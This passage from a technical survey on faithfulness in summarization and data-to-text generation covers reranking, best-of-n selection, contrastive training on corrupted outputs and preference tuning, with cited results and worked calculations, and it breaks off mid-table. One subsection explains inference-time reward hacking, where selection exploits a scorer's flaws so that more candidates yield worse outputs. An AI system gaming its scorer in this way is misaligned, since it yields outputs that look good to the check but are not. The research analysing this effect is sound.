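Reranking leaves the generator unchanged. Unlike critic-driven decoding, it waits until the generator has finished several outputs, called candidates, before comparing each one with the source. A separate scorer rates the candidates, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

### When reranking can work

Reranking succeeds only if at least one of the k candidates is faithful and the scorer can recognize it. Suppose 40 percent of a generator's outputs are faithful. The scorer passes or fails each candidate, and the system picks at random among those that pass, or among all of them if none do. If the scorer is equally accurate on faithful and unfaithful candidates, the final output is faithful this often:

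| Candidates | Perfect scorer | 90% accurate | 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 59% | 50% |
| 5 | 92% | 81% | 59% |
| 10 | 99% | 85% | 61% |

A perfect scorer fails only when every candidate is unfaithful, which has a probability of 0.6^k. With an imperfect scorer, extra candidates stop helping once it is nearly certain that at least one will pass. The result then depends on the share of passing candidates that are faithful:

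$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)(1-a)}$$

Here p is the share of faithful outputs and a is the scorer's accuracy. The limit is 86 percent for the scorer that is 90 percent accurate and 61 percent for the one that is 70 percent accurate.

The calculation assumes the candidates are independent. Beam search often produces near-copies that share the same mistake, so ten of its candidates may be no more useful than a much smaller number of independent ones.

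### Early entailment models

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, tested whether entailment models could do the scoring. Their score for a summary S of a document D is

$$\sigma(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{d\in D} N(d,s_j)$$

N(d, s_j) is the probability that source sentence d entails summary sentence s_j, and n is the number of summary sentences. AlignScore later used the same pattern with longer chunks of the source.

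The researchers had crowd workers check five candidate summaries for each of 200 CNN/DailyMail articles. For 107 articles, the five included both correct and incorrect summaries, so a good scorer could always have picked a correct one. The generator's own first choice was incorrect in 42.1 percent of these cases. Reranking with two of the five entailment models raised this error rate, and two others lowered it slightly, to 39.3 and 38.3 percent. The strongest model, based on BERT, lowered it to 28.0 percent.

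Reranking did not help on new articles, where the number of incorrect summaries rose from 26 to 29 out of 100. Falke and colleagues used ESIM, which had reached 39.3 percent, because they didn't yet have the BERT model for this test. The increase could easily be chance, but ESIM also had to choose among 100 candidates instead of five, which gave it more opportunities to overrate a bad one.

One source sentence reported that a home built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection a day after his death. All five models gave a probability of at least 96 percent to a summary sentence saying the home "was built for inspection". Nearly all of the summary sentence's words come from the source, but the relation between them is wrong. Falke and colleagues suggest that the models relied on word overlap and that their training data differed too much from news.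 Given one correct and one incorrect sentence, the models scored the incorrect one higher in 32 to 43 percent of pairs, while people chose it in 16 percent.

### What later scorers do better

Later scorers were trained on more varied data and can process longer passages at once. In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) planted a known number of errors in 370 summaries of political opinion articles and used them to compare several scorers. AlignScore picked the more faithful summary in 77 percent of pairs, and the fact-checking model MiniCheck in 75 percent. SummaC, an older scorer built on an entailment model, was right in 32 percent, which is worse than guessing.

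Scores from a Mistral 7B model prompted as a judge correlated best with the true scores (0.71, against 0.65 for AlignScore), but the model picked the better summary in only 54 percent of pairs. Its 1-to-5 scale may have produced many ties. Reranking depends on telling apart candidates for the same source, so a high overall correlation isn't enough. The planted errors were also fairly blatant, such as reversed claims and arguments from the opposing side.

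Tamber and colleagues found that the largest language models tended to detect hallucinations best, even without training for the task, but that all methods were only modestly effective and did especially badly on FaithBench. Some judges are also far too strict. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), three judge models passed only 25.6, 21.6 and 2.3 percent of the answers that human annotators had found free of hallucinations. If a judge as strict as the third gives only a yes or no, it will usually reject every candidate, and the reranker will have no basis for choosing among them.

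### Reranking news summaries

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, reranked ten beam search candidates from BART. They combined four automatic measures into one score:

- FactCC, a classifier for whole summaries.
- DAE, which looks for unsupported grammatical relations between words.
- QuestEval, which compares answers to questions.
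- BS-Fact, which measures how closely the summary's words match words in the source, using vectors from a language model.

They set the weights by linear regression on human judgments of faithfulness.

Combining the measures was necessary because selecting by one often did little to improve the others. On XSum, choosing the candidate with the best FactCC score raised that score from 23.0 to 41.9, but the DAE error rate stayed at 63.5 percent and QuestEval at 37.0. Selecting by the combined score raised both FactCC and QuestEval to 40.1 and lowered the DAE error rate to 51.5 percent.

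Wan and colleagues also found that the best score in the beam rose with beam size, while the score of the generator's first choice hardly changed. They conclude that larger beams contain more faithful summaries. The rise is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the maximum of any score tends to rise with more candidates, even if the score is mostly noise.

### Looking ahead before choosing a word

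Reranking can't help if beam search has already discarded every faithful continuation. Wan and colleagues' second method, lookahead, therefore applies a faithfulness score during the search. For each of the five most probable next words, the model writes out the rest of the summary by greedy decoding, and BS-Fact scores the completed text. The search then ranks each word by

$$f(y_t)=\log p(y_1,\dots,y_t\mid x)+w\cdot h(\text{completed summary},x)$$

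where h is the faithfulness score and w its weight, which they set to 55 for XSum.

Suppose a model describing the patient table has written "is given" so far. It assigns "amoxicillin" a probability of 0.55 and "antibiotics" 0.45, so their log probabilities are −0.60 and −0.80. If the completed sentences have faithfulness scores of 0.89 and 0.91, adding 55 times each score to the log probability gives totals of 48.35 and 49.25, and the search ranks "antibiotics" higher. The weight has to be large because BS-Fact scores vary little from one summary to another.

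Scoring works better when the partial summary is completed first. With greedy decoding, Wan and colleagues reduced the DAE error rate from 65.4 to 64.1 percent by scoring only the words written so far, and to 60.5 percent by scoring completed summaries.

Three annotators judged each system's summaries of 200 XSum articles for faithfulness. In a separate test of informativeness, annotators picked the most and least informative of the five systems' summaries. The last column shows how often they picked each system as best minus how often they picked it as worst, in percentage points:

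| Decoding | No factual error | Major error | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 32.0% | 55.0% | −20.5 |
| Greedy | 45.0% | 43.0% | 3.0 |
| Beam search | 43.5% | 44.5% | 1.8 |
| Beam search with reranking | 49.5% | 36.5% | 1.0 |
| Beam search with lookahead | 56.5% | 31.5% | 17.7 |

The 6-point gain from reranking could be chance in a sample of this size, but the 13-point gain from lookahead probably isn't. On CNN/DailyMail, 98.0 percent of the ordinary beam search summaries already had no errors, so there was little room to improve. Both methods reached 98.5 percent.

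A summarizer can also become more faithful by copying more. In relative terms, lookahead raised the share of faithful XSum summaries by 29.89 percent over beam search and lowered abstractiveness by 7.27 percent. Wan and colleagues measured abstractiveness with MINT, which gives lower scores to summaries that copy more. The two percentages come from different scales, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the gain is due to copying. Adding MINT to the lookahead score recovered some abstractiveness but slightly reduced faithfulness.

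### The computing cost and distillation

Lookahead is slow because the model writes and scores many summaries that it then throws away. On one graphics processor, it took 33 hours for XSum, compared with about 4 hours for ordinary beam search.

To avoid this cost, Wan and colleagues used the slow methods to write summaries of the training articles, then trained a new BART model on them together with the original references:

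$$L = L_{\text{reference}} + \lambda\,L_{\text{generated}}$$

Both terms are the usual maximum likelihood loss, and λ was 1. The new model, the student, needs only greedy decoding. In this experiment the reranking teacher used BS-Fact alone:

| System | Seconds per summary | DAE error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BART, greedy | 0.39 | 65.4% |
| Reranking | 0.77 | 56.3% |
| Student of reranking | 0.47 | 58.8% |
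| Lookahead | 3.00 | 52.5% |
| Student of lookahead | 0.49 | 58.0% |

The students kept 73 and 57 percent of their teachers' improvement over ordinary BART. They still learned from the original references, which include facts missing from the sources, and this may have limited their gains.

A student can also rerank its own outputs to produce training data for the next student. After five rounds, the DAE error rate had fallen to 45.9 percent, but ROUGE-L had dropped from 36.6 after the first round to 33.6. This may only mean that the summaries contained fewer of the references' unsupported facts, or they may have left out important content. The human evaluation didn't include any of the students.

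### Checking text against data

Faithfulness is easier to score when the input is structured. A table or set of triples is a short, complete list of facts, so a scorer can look for each fact in the text and treat anything else as an addition. An article contains much more information, most of which a summary should omit, and a faithful summary may combine several sentences or draw an inference. Structured data also makes it easy to create incorrect texts for training the scorer.

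Harkous, Groves and Saffari (2020), in *Have Your Text and Use It Too!*, did this for their system DataTuner. They started from correct pairs of data and text and damaged the text in four ways:

- For an omission, they removed the shortest sentence.
- For a repetition, they inserted one of the text's sentences a second time.
- For a hallucination, they inserted a sentence from another example.
- For a value error, they replaced a value in the text with a different value from the same data.

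The last kind trains the classifier to catch false relations between supported words, such as "a cough due to antibiotics" in the patient example.

DataTuner's generator is a fine-tuned GPT-2 with a beam of five. Its classifier moves candidates it labels "accurate" to the top, and the generator's probabilities settle ties. On artificial errors like those in its training data, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 97 or 98 percent. Crowd workers then judged 150 real outputs per dataset, and the classifier judged the full test sets. Each cell gives the share of accurate texts without and with reranking:

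| Dataset | Crowd workers | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | 80.0% → 84.0% | 81.4% → 91.7% |
| Cleaned E2E | 90.7% → 92.0% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| ViGGO | 82.7% → 86.0% | 92.8% → 97.2% |
| LDC2017T10 (graphs of sentence meaning) | 77.3% → 78.0% | 70.5% → 81.8% |

Crowd workers rated 14 more of 600 texts accurate with reranking than without it. The classifier's scores suggest a much larger benefit on WebNLG and LDC2017T10, but the system had used that classifier to select its outputs. Much of DataTuner's advantage came from its generator, which was accurate on 80.0 percent of WebNLG inputs without reranking, compared with 44.0 percent for the best earlier system.

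Simpler scorers use handwritten rules to look for each value in the text. These work when values appear word for word, but they can miss "UK" when the value is "United Kingdom". On WebNLG, they accepted only 41.2 percent of the human references. An earlier ViGGO system used similar rules for reranking. By those rules, 90.9 percent of its outputs were accurate, compared with 74.5 percent of DataTuner's. Crowd workers rated DataTuner higher, at 86.0 percent accurate to the earlier system's 80.7 percent, but that difference was not statistically significant.

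### Swapping names and numbers

If all the candidates contain the same invented name, a program can edit them to create better ones. In *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for names and quantities in BART's XSum summaries that didn't occur in the article. They replaced each with others of the same type from the article, such as one date with another. A trained classifier then chose among the new versions and the original. For one article, BART wrote that Ban Ki-moon had won a second term as UN secretary-general in 2007, and the method changed the date to 21 June 2011, as in the article.

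Chen and colleagues first tried a general entailment model, but it did not select candidates well enough. To train the classifier, they took references whose names and numbers all occurred in the article and made incorrect versions by swapping those names and numbers.

The method changed 13.3 percent of the summaries. Two experts, with a third checking their agreement, judged 95 of the changed ones:

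| Summary | Faithful | Extrinsic hallucination | Intrinsic hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.8% | 71.7% | 1.7% |
| After the swap | 59.5% | 9.2% | 29.1% |

If this sample is representative, the share of faithful summaries in the whole test set rose by nearly 5 percentage points. But many extrinsic hallucinations became intrinsic ones, which a simple check of names and numbers against the source would miss.

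One summary correctly gave Helmut Kohl's age at death as 87, but the article didn't mention his age. The method replaced 87 with 39, a number that did appear in the article. No swap could have made the summary faithful, and the classifier failed to keep the original, which was at least true. Another article implied that there were three fugitives without stating the number, and the method changed a correct "three" to "two".

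### Best-of-n with large language models

With large language models, researchers usually sample n complete answers and keep the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-n. Ri and colleagues used it to summarize one political side's view of an issue. Llama 3.1 8B wrote nine summaries, and Qwen2.5 14B scored each for faithfulness and coverage of the main arguments.

Human annotators listed the key points in the articles and the summaries. The share of a summary's points that the articles supported rose from 64.2 percent for a single summary to 67.3 percent for the best of nine. Coverage rose from 34.7 to 41.0 percent. The average number of supported points per summary rose from 1.34 to 1.54, while the number of unsupported points barely fell, from 0.77 to 0.74. Most of the gain in faithfulness therefore came from adding supported points rather than removing unsupported ones.

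The selected summaries didn't copy more from the articles than summaries generated without selection. The share of four-word sequences absent from the articles rose slightly, from 93.0 to 94.9 percent. Asking the model to revise its own summary, or having several copies of it debate, did not improve faithfulness.

### How flaws in the score grow with k

In the first table of this section, the scorer's mistakes were random, so extra candidates stopped helping but did no harm. A mistake that produces a very high score is worse. Suppose 40 percent of candidates are faithful and score 0.8, while 59 percent are unfaithful and score 0.3. The last 1 percent are unfaithful but score 0.95, perhaps because, like the sentence about Fraser's home, they reuse the source's words. The final output is faithful if the candidates include at least one faithful text and none of the overrated ones, which has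 a probability of 0.99^k − 0.59^k:

| Candidates | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final output faithful | 40% | 88% | 90% | 61% | 37% |

This scorer misjudges only one candidate in a hundred, but using it to rerank 100 candidates does worse than taking the first one. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under common assumptions, the true quality of best-of-n outputs changes direction at most once as n grows, so it can rise and then fall, as in this example, or keep rising. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the rise and fall in practice on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems.

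A second scorer can reveal the problem. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained scorers that differed in their pretraining random seed but were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. Each scorer rated its own best-of-n choices much higher than the others did. When a single scorer was used to select summaries of Reddit posts, a larger scorer trained on the same data rated 85.3 percent of them above the unranked model's. Averaging five scorers raised that share to 90 percent.

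Averaging several scorers doesn't help when they all share a flaw. When Eisenstein and colleagues used entailment scores to train an XSum summarizer by reinforcement learning, the summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, and averaging scorers did not prevent this. A reranker can also get high scores by choosing short, vague summaries.

Another precaution is to rely less on the top score. Soft best-of-n, one of the methods Khalaf and colleagues study, picks candidate i at random with probability

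$$P(i)=\frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

where r_i is its score. A small λ makes the choice nearly random, and a large one gives ordinary best-of-n. Their procedure for setting λ or n needs examples with both the scorer's ratings and the true quality, which for faithfulness would usually mean human annotation. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* instead lowers the scores of candidates unlike those the scorer knows, and on GSM8K its accuracy kept improving as the number of candidates grew.

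## Contrastive training on corrupted outputs

Unlike reranking, contrastive training changes the generator. Maximum likelihood training uses only references, so it gives the network no examples of unfaithful text. It raises the probability of the reference word and lowers that of the other words, without singling out mistakes the network is likely to make. Contrastive training adds unfaithful outputs, called negatives, and trains the network to tell them from faithful ones, called positives.

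### Penalizing the words of a bad output

The simplest approach is to make the words of a negative less probable. Sean Welleck and colleagues introduced unlikelihood training to stop models from repeating themselves, and other researchers have applied it to hallucinations. For each word y′_t of a negative, it adds the loss

$$-\log\left(1-p(y'_t \mid y'_1,\dots,y'_{t-1},x)\right)$$

When a model describing the patient table lowers the probability of "amoxicillin" from 0.55 to 0.05, the loss falls from 0.80 to 0.05. The loss doesn't determine which words gain the probability that "amoxicillin" loses, and *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) points out that irrelevant words can gain it.

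Penalizing every word in the negative also penalizes the correct words it shares with the reference. Suppose the two texts differ in a single word. Every word before the difference follows the same prefix in both, so training rewards it in the reference and penalizes it in the negative. If the two losses have equal weight, their sum for such a word is −log p − log(1−p), which is lowest at p = 0.5. The model would learn to give a word like "is" a probability of only 0.5, even where no other word could follow.

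### Comparing whole summaries

Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, avoid this by comparing representations of whole summaries. An article has a set P of positives and a set N of negatives, and its loss is

$$l = -\frac{1}{\binom{|P|}{2}}\sum_{\substack{y_i,y_j\in P\\ y_i\neq y_j}}\log\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(h_i,h_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{y_k\in P\cup N,\;y_k\neq y_i}\exp(\text{sim}(h_i,h_k)/\tau)}$$

Here the vector h_i represents summary y_i and is the average of the decoder's last-layer outputs over all the summary's tokens, passed through a small extra network. Sim is cosine similarity, and the temperature τ, which controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity, is 1. The factor in front divides by the number of pairs of positives.

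Suppose two positives have a similarity of 0.9, and one negative has a similarity of 0.8 to the first positive. The fraction is 2.46/(2.46 + 2.23) = 0.52, which gives a loss of 0.64. If training lowers the negative's similarity to −0.5, the fraction rises to 0.80 and the loss falls to 0.22.

The full objective adds this to the usual maximum likelihood loss, also called cross-entropy:

$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda L_{CL}$$

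L_CL is the sum of l over all articles, and λ is 1. The contrastive part affects the generated text indirectly, by changing the vectors from which the network computes each word's probability.

### How CLIFF makes its examples

The two positive examples are the reference and a version of it translated into German and back, which changes the wording but usually keeps the meaning. Cao and Wang discard a back-translation if it introduces a new name.

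To design the negatives, they first had annotators mark the errors in 600 summaries by BART and PEGASUS. On XSum, 58.7 percent of BART's summaries contained an extrinsic error, and over 55 percent of the intrinsic errors involved names. The models also tended to assign a lower probability to the first token of an invented name. In one summary, BART gave a probability of 0.10 to the first token of "Manchester City", which was wrong, and 0.92 to "Wayne", a first name that was correct but missing from the article.

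Four kinds of negative came out of this. In the paper's example, the reference says that a rare owl, found emaciated in Flintshire, is recovering:

- **Entity swap**: another name of the same type from the article replaces a name in the reference. "Flintshire" becomes "Bettisfield".
- **Masking and refilling**: a BART model that doesn't receive the article fills a gap in the reference. The owl now comes from "a field in South Yorkshire". A second version masks two grammatically related phrases, and the owl turns up dead in London.
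- **Regeneration**: a summarizer receives the article and the start of the reference, then writes the rest. It puts the owl in Nottinghamshire.
- **Low-confidence outputs**: the program keeps a summarizer's own summary if the first token of a name or number has a low probability. This one describes an injured golden owl from a coal mine in Lancashire.

### Results on news summaries

The table gives QuestEval scores. "Other articles" means that the negatives were simply the summaries of other articles in the same training batch.

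| Training | XSum, BART | XSum, PEGASUS | CNN/DailyMail, BART | CNN/DailyMail, PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 33.09 | 32.50 | 50.94 | 50.21 |
| Other articles | 33.18 | 32.64 | 50.99 | 51.03 |
| Entity swap | 33.30 | 33.09 | 51.05 | 51.16 |
| Refilled names | 33.32 | 33.09 | 50.98 | 51.13 |
| Refilled relations | 33.35 | 33.06 | 51.03 | 51.17 |
| Low-confidence outputs | 33.35 | 33.21 | 51.05 | 50.85 |

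Every kind of negative example raised the QuestEval score, but by less than one point. Low-confidence outputs worked best on XSum, though refilled relations did equally well for BART. For PEGASUS on CNN/DailyMail, low-confidence outputs did worse than summaries of other articles, which alone produced most of the available gain. Mixing kinds could help further, as when low-confidence outputs and entity swaps together raised BART's CNN/DailyMail score to 51.32. QuestEval is only a rough guide, since its correlation with the share of wrong tokens was −0.43 on XSum and −0.33 on CNN/DailyMail.

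Human judgments show a clearer effect. Three judges compared summaries of 100 articles from each dataset with those of BART trained by cross-entropy alone. Each cell gives the percentage that were more faithful, then the percentage that were less faithful:

| Method | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Reranking by FactCC | 23.7 / 4.7 | 4.7 / 0.7 |
| Unlikelihood, refilled names | 26.3 / 11.7 | 17.3 / 3.0 |
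| Contrastive, other articles | 21.7 / 10.3 | 20.7 / 2.3 |
| Contrastive, low-confidence outputs | 31.3 / 7.0 | 20.0 / 2.3 |

On XSum, contrastive training with low-confidence outputs had the largest lead, 24 points, but reranking reached 19 points without any retraining. On CNN/DailyMail, the carefully chosen negatives did no better than the arbitrary ones. The judges also rated informativeness. With low-confidence outputs, they found XSum summaries more informative in 8.7 percent of cases and less informative in 13.0 percent. On CNN/DailyMail, they found summaries more informative in 15.7 percent of cases and less informative in 8.7 percent.

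Contrastive training also corrected errors more usefully than reranking or unlikelihood training did, because it more often replaced a wrong detail with the right one instead of deleting it.

### Choosing which words to corrupt

CLIFF's edited negatives depend on names and grammatical relations, which may miss other facts. *CO2Sum* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses a language model to find the words that matter. It repeatedly deletes short spans from a reference sentence to produce many shortened versions. A small GPT-2 model ranks these by their probability, then by how well they predict the next sentence. Neighboring sentences in a summary may not follow from each other, so the next sentence is taken from the article, where it follows the sentence that best matches the reference. *CO2Sum* treats the words of the top-ranked version as the factual core and replaces some of them with similar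 words from the article.

CO2Sum then applies two losses. In the encoder, it pulls the vector of the article toward that of the reference and away from that of the negative:

$$L_{Enc}=-\log\frac{\exp(H(S)\cdot H(T_{gold})/\gamma)}{\sum_i\exp(H(S)\cdot H(T_{neg,i})/\gamma)}$$

H is the average encoder output for a text, S the article, T_gold the reference and T_neg,i the i-th negative. The temperature γ is 0.1. The decoder loss compares log probabilities, but only at the set R of positions where the program replaced a word:

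$$L_{Dec}=\max\left\{\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}\left(\log p(T_{neg,i})-\log p(T_{gold,i})\right)+\eta,\;0\right\}$$

In this formula, i is a position in the text, and η is the lead in log-probability that the correct words must have. Suppose the reference has word A, with probability 0.45, and the negative has B, with 0.55. With η = 1, the loss is 1.20. Once A has 0.8 and B has 0.1, the loss is zero and training stops pushing them apart. Ignoring positions where the two texts match protects the words they share. On CNN/DailyMail, this method scored 73.22 on QAGS, another question-answering measure, compared with 71.57 for a version that used every position and 70.15 for ordinary BART.

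| Training | CNN/DailyMail: QAGS | QuestEval | ROUGE-L | XSum: QAGS | QuestEval | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 70.15 | 30.68 | 41.83 | 13.19 | 15.57 | 34.63 |
| Encoder loss | 72.28 | 30.67 | 40.86 | 13.53 | 16.64 | 31.80 |
| Decoder loss | 73.22 | 30.79 | 40.68 | 13.27 | 16.73 | 31.56 |
| Both | 73.87 | 30.73 | 40.53 | 13.48 | 16.86 | 31.43 |

QAGS scores rose mainly on CNN/DailyMail, while QuestEval scores rose only on XSum. Liu and colleagues report no human ratings that could settle where the method helped. ROUGE-L fell by 3.2 points on XSum, which may partly be because the method's summaries leave out unsupported facts that appear in the references.

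### Why the choice of negatives matters

A model learns little from errors it would never make. Liu and colleagues trained with the decoder loss on CNN/DailyMail and varied the share of words they replaced. QAGS fell from 73.22 with 15 percent replaced to 71.43 with 30 percent and 69.79 with 40 percent, slightly below ordinary BART. The score also varied with the choice of words, from 70.72 for random words to 72.17 for words in names and 72.82 for words chosen by the language model. Creating new negatives throughout training added another 0.4 points.

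Adams, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *What are the Desired Characteristics of Calibration Sets?*, examined the choice more systematically. They used long documents (hospital notes, chemistry papers and biomedical papers). For each training document, they made 60 negatives by swapping entities or masking and refilling. The six positives were the reference and five GPT-3 paraphrases. They then trained the summarizer PRIMERA many times with a contrastive loss like CLIFF's, changing only the rule for picking two positives and two negatives.

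A "hard" set contains the negatives that the model finds most probable and the positives it finds least probable. An "easy" set is the reverse. The table shows the improvement in a combined automatic faithfulness score over ordinary fine-tuning, in standard deviations:

| Rule for picking the set | Hospital notes | Chemistry | Biomedicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.174 | 0.215 | 0.147 | 0.179 |
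| Easy | 0.177 | 0.002 | 0.071 | 0.083 |
| Small gap in faithfulness | 0.297 | 0.112 | 0.039 | 0.149 |
| Large gap in faithfulness | 0.313 | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.114 |
| Random | 0.133 | 0.085 | 0.165 | 0.128 |

Hard sets were best on average, which supports Cao and Wang's use of a model's own mistakes. But most of their advantage over easy sets came from chemistry, and they had no advantage on hospital notes. Adams and colleagues describe these patterns as trends, not causes, because a rule that changes one property of a set usually changes others. Sets with similar wording did better than sets with varied wording (0.170 against 0.121), the opposite of what they had expected. Gains were largest on hospital notes, whose references contain many unsupported statements.

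Four chemists among the paper's authors also marked errors in generated abstracts for 25 chemistry papers. Training on hard sets reduced the average from 3.24 to 1.90 errors per abstract, but the abstracts ranked slightly lower for relevance. Some of the reduction may come from shorter abstracts, since longer summaries tended to get lower faithfulness scores in these experiments (a correlation of −0.75). In the paper's example, the most faithful abstract is much shorter than the others.

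Negatives can also be so close to the reference that the altered text is still true. Bettisfield is a village in the historic county of Flintshire, so CLIFF's swapped sentence about the owl may be correct. Training can also penalize words that the negative shares with the reference. BART's FactCC score on CNN/DailyMail was 49.07 before Cao and Wang trained it on entity swaps. Unlikelihood training lowered the score to 32.37, while their contrastive loss raised it to 50.96 with the same negatives. Unlikelihood training did less damage with refilled names, lowering the score only to 48.57.

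### Descriptions of data

The first of these methods for data-to-text generation predates CLIFF. Uehara, Ishigaki and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Contrastive Examples for Data-to-Text Generation*, generated Japanese stock market comments from price series. They made negatives by swapping eight common terms, such as "rebound" and "continual rise", which both mean that the price went up, though a rebound follows a fall. Unlikelihood training lowered the rate of wrong terms from 7.69 to 6.16 percent. A loss that requires a margin between the right and wrong word, like CO2Sum's decoder loss, lowered it to 6.08 percent.

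This margin loss worked better with negatives that swapped similar terms. Swapping only terms for the same direction of movement lowered the rate to 5.37 percent, while swapping rises for falls left it at 7.77 percent. The baseline mostly confused similar terms, so the more useful negatives again matched mistakes the model already made.

The benefit was mostly limited to the kinds of errors that the negatives covered. A finance expert compared 40 cases in which the two systems had chosen different terms, and preferred the new system 32 times and the baseline 5 times. On 100 random comments, the count was 19 to 18. Both systems also wrote that US stocks had fallen on a day when they had risen, an error that none of the negatives addressed.

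Nan, Flores and colleagues (2022), in *R2D2*, trained T5 on tables. They replaced a name in the reference with another from the same column, penalized only the replaced words, and trained the decoder to flag replacements. Three evaluators judged 200 outputs from each dataset. The share of faithful outputs rose from 61.3 to 68.7 percent on FeTaQA, which asks questions about tables, and from 81.0 to 83.2 percent on ToTTo. It barely changed on LogicNLG (40.7 to 41.2 percent), whose sentences often compare rows. If a sentence says that a team won more than ten games, and several teams in the table did, swapping in one of the others produces another true sentence, which training penalizes. For ToTTo, Nan and colleagues suspect that the remaining errors are mostly wrong relations, which swapping names can't teach a model to avoid. Using more than three to five corrupted references per example usually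 brought no further gain.

Obvious negatives worked in one case. In *Generating Faithful Text From a Knowledge Graph with Noisy Reference Text*, Hashem, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a model to describe houses for sale, using advertisements for quite different houses as negatives. The contrastive loss alone raised FactCC from 49.5 to 63.0. On GenWiki, a cleaner dataset drawn from Wikipedia, it raised FactCC only from 79.9 to 81.5, and another automatic measure fell slightly. Advertisements share many stock phrases, such as those about nearby schools and shops, so pushing the model away from other advertisements may have discouraged these phrases in general.

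The evidence for data-to-text generation is thin. The three studies used different losses on small models, and only Nan and colleagues had people check ordinary outputs from several datasets. Their best results also combined two new objectives. Duong and colleagues have since run CLIFF on larger decoder-only models, and their own method takes some of its negative examples from a model without access to the source. In dialogue, *Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations* (2022) applies the contrast to spans instead of whole sentences.

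### Which cause the training treats

Contrastive training mainly targets language-model dominance. A language model assigns a refilled name a high probability even without the article, so a network that learns to reject such names should have to use the article more. The training does little about exposure bias, since most negatives are edited references and the model isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes. It also doesn't remove reference divergence, because the positives are the references and their paraphrases, including any added facts. Hashem and colleagues note that some hallucinations remain for this reason.

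Even the effect on dominance is uncertain, because CLIFF's loss compares summaries with one another, not with the article. Both positives say "Flintshire" and the negative says "Bettisfield", so the network could tell the negative from the positives by the name alone. CO2Sum's encoder loss is harder to satisfy this way because it compares each summary with the article.

None of these studies measured source contribution before and after training, the way Voita and colleagues did for minimum risk training and word dropout. Liu and colleagues came closest by using their trained encoder to score summaries in which more and more words were replaced with words from the article. The altered summaries shared more words with the article, yet the encoder rated them as less similar to it. So the encoder had learned something about the facts in the article, but the test doesn't show whether the decoder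 relied more on those facts when choosing its words.

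## Preference tuning and reinforcement learning for faithfulness

Preference tuning directly adjusts the probabilities a generator assigns to outputs, whereas CLIFF's contrastive loss changes the vectors from which the generator computes them. Given two outputs for the same source, preference tuning makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Developers often use it to fit chat models to human preferences, but for faithfulness, the preferred output is the one with better support in the source. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes new outputs throughout training, and a scorer rates each one.

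### The preference loss

Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced the best-known version, direct preference optimization (DPO), in 2023. For a source x, a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻, the loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here p is the model in training and p₀ is a frozen copy from before preference tuning. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1+e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each fraction measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an output. With a large β, a small change in these fractions is enough to make the loss low, so the model stays close to p₀.

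Suppose two descriptions of the patient differ only in the last word. The preferred one ends in "antibiotics", with probability 0.45, and the rejected one in "amoxicillin", with probability 0.55. Before training, each word's current probability divided by its starting probability is 1, and the loss is 0.69. If training moves the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.1, the loss with β = 1 falls to 0.10. Each earlier word follows the same prefix in both texts, so its probabilities cancel out in the loss. Unlikelihood training doesn't have this cancellation and can lower the probability of words that the two texts share.

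CLIFF's loss compares summaries with one another, whereas every probability in the preference loss depends on the source. Minimizing the preference loss still doesn't guarantee that the model will use the source more. If the rejected outputs have a recognizable style, the model can lower the loss by avoiding that style regardless of the source.

The loss also depends only on the gap between the two outputs. If "antibiotics" falls to 0.2 and "amoxicillin" to 0.02, the loss is 0.08, lower than before, even though the correct word is less likely than at the start. The remaining 78 percent of the probability has gone to other words, which may be worse.

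### How SCOPE makes its rejected outputs

Duong and colleagues designed SCOPE to produce preference pairs without annotators or outside tools. It has four steps:

1. Split the training data into two halves.
2. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the first half by maximum likelihood.
3. For each source in the second half, generate an unfaithful output from two models. At each step, the next word comes from the fine-tuned model with probability 1 − α, and from the original pretrained model, which doesn't receive the source, with probability α.
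4. Tune the fine-tuned model to prefer the reference over the unfaithful output, with β = 0.1.

For the patient table, the fine-tuned model might write "45 y.o. male with a cough due to", and the source-free model might add "asthma". The fine-tuned model would then continue from that mistake. The resulting text is fluent and mostly on topic, but some of its words come from general language patterns rather than the table.

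Fine-tuning on half the data usually lowered scores only slightly. On ToTTo's validation set, Llama 2 7B had an entailment score of 45.6 with half the data and 46.0 with all of it. The drop was larger on E2E, from 87.4 to 80.9.

### Choosing the noise level

The noise level α determines whether preference tuning works at all. Duong and colleagues tracked the probabilities of the references and the rejected outputs during training on ToTTo:

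| Noise level | Rejected outputs | Probabilities during training | Resulting model |
|---|---|---|---|
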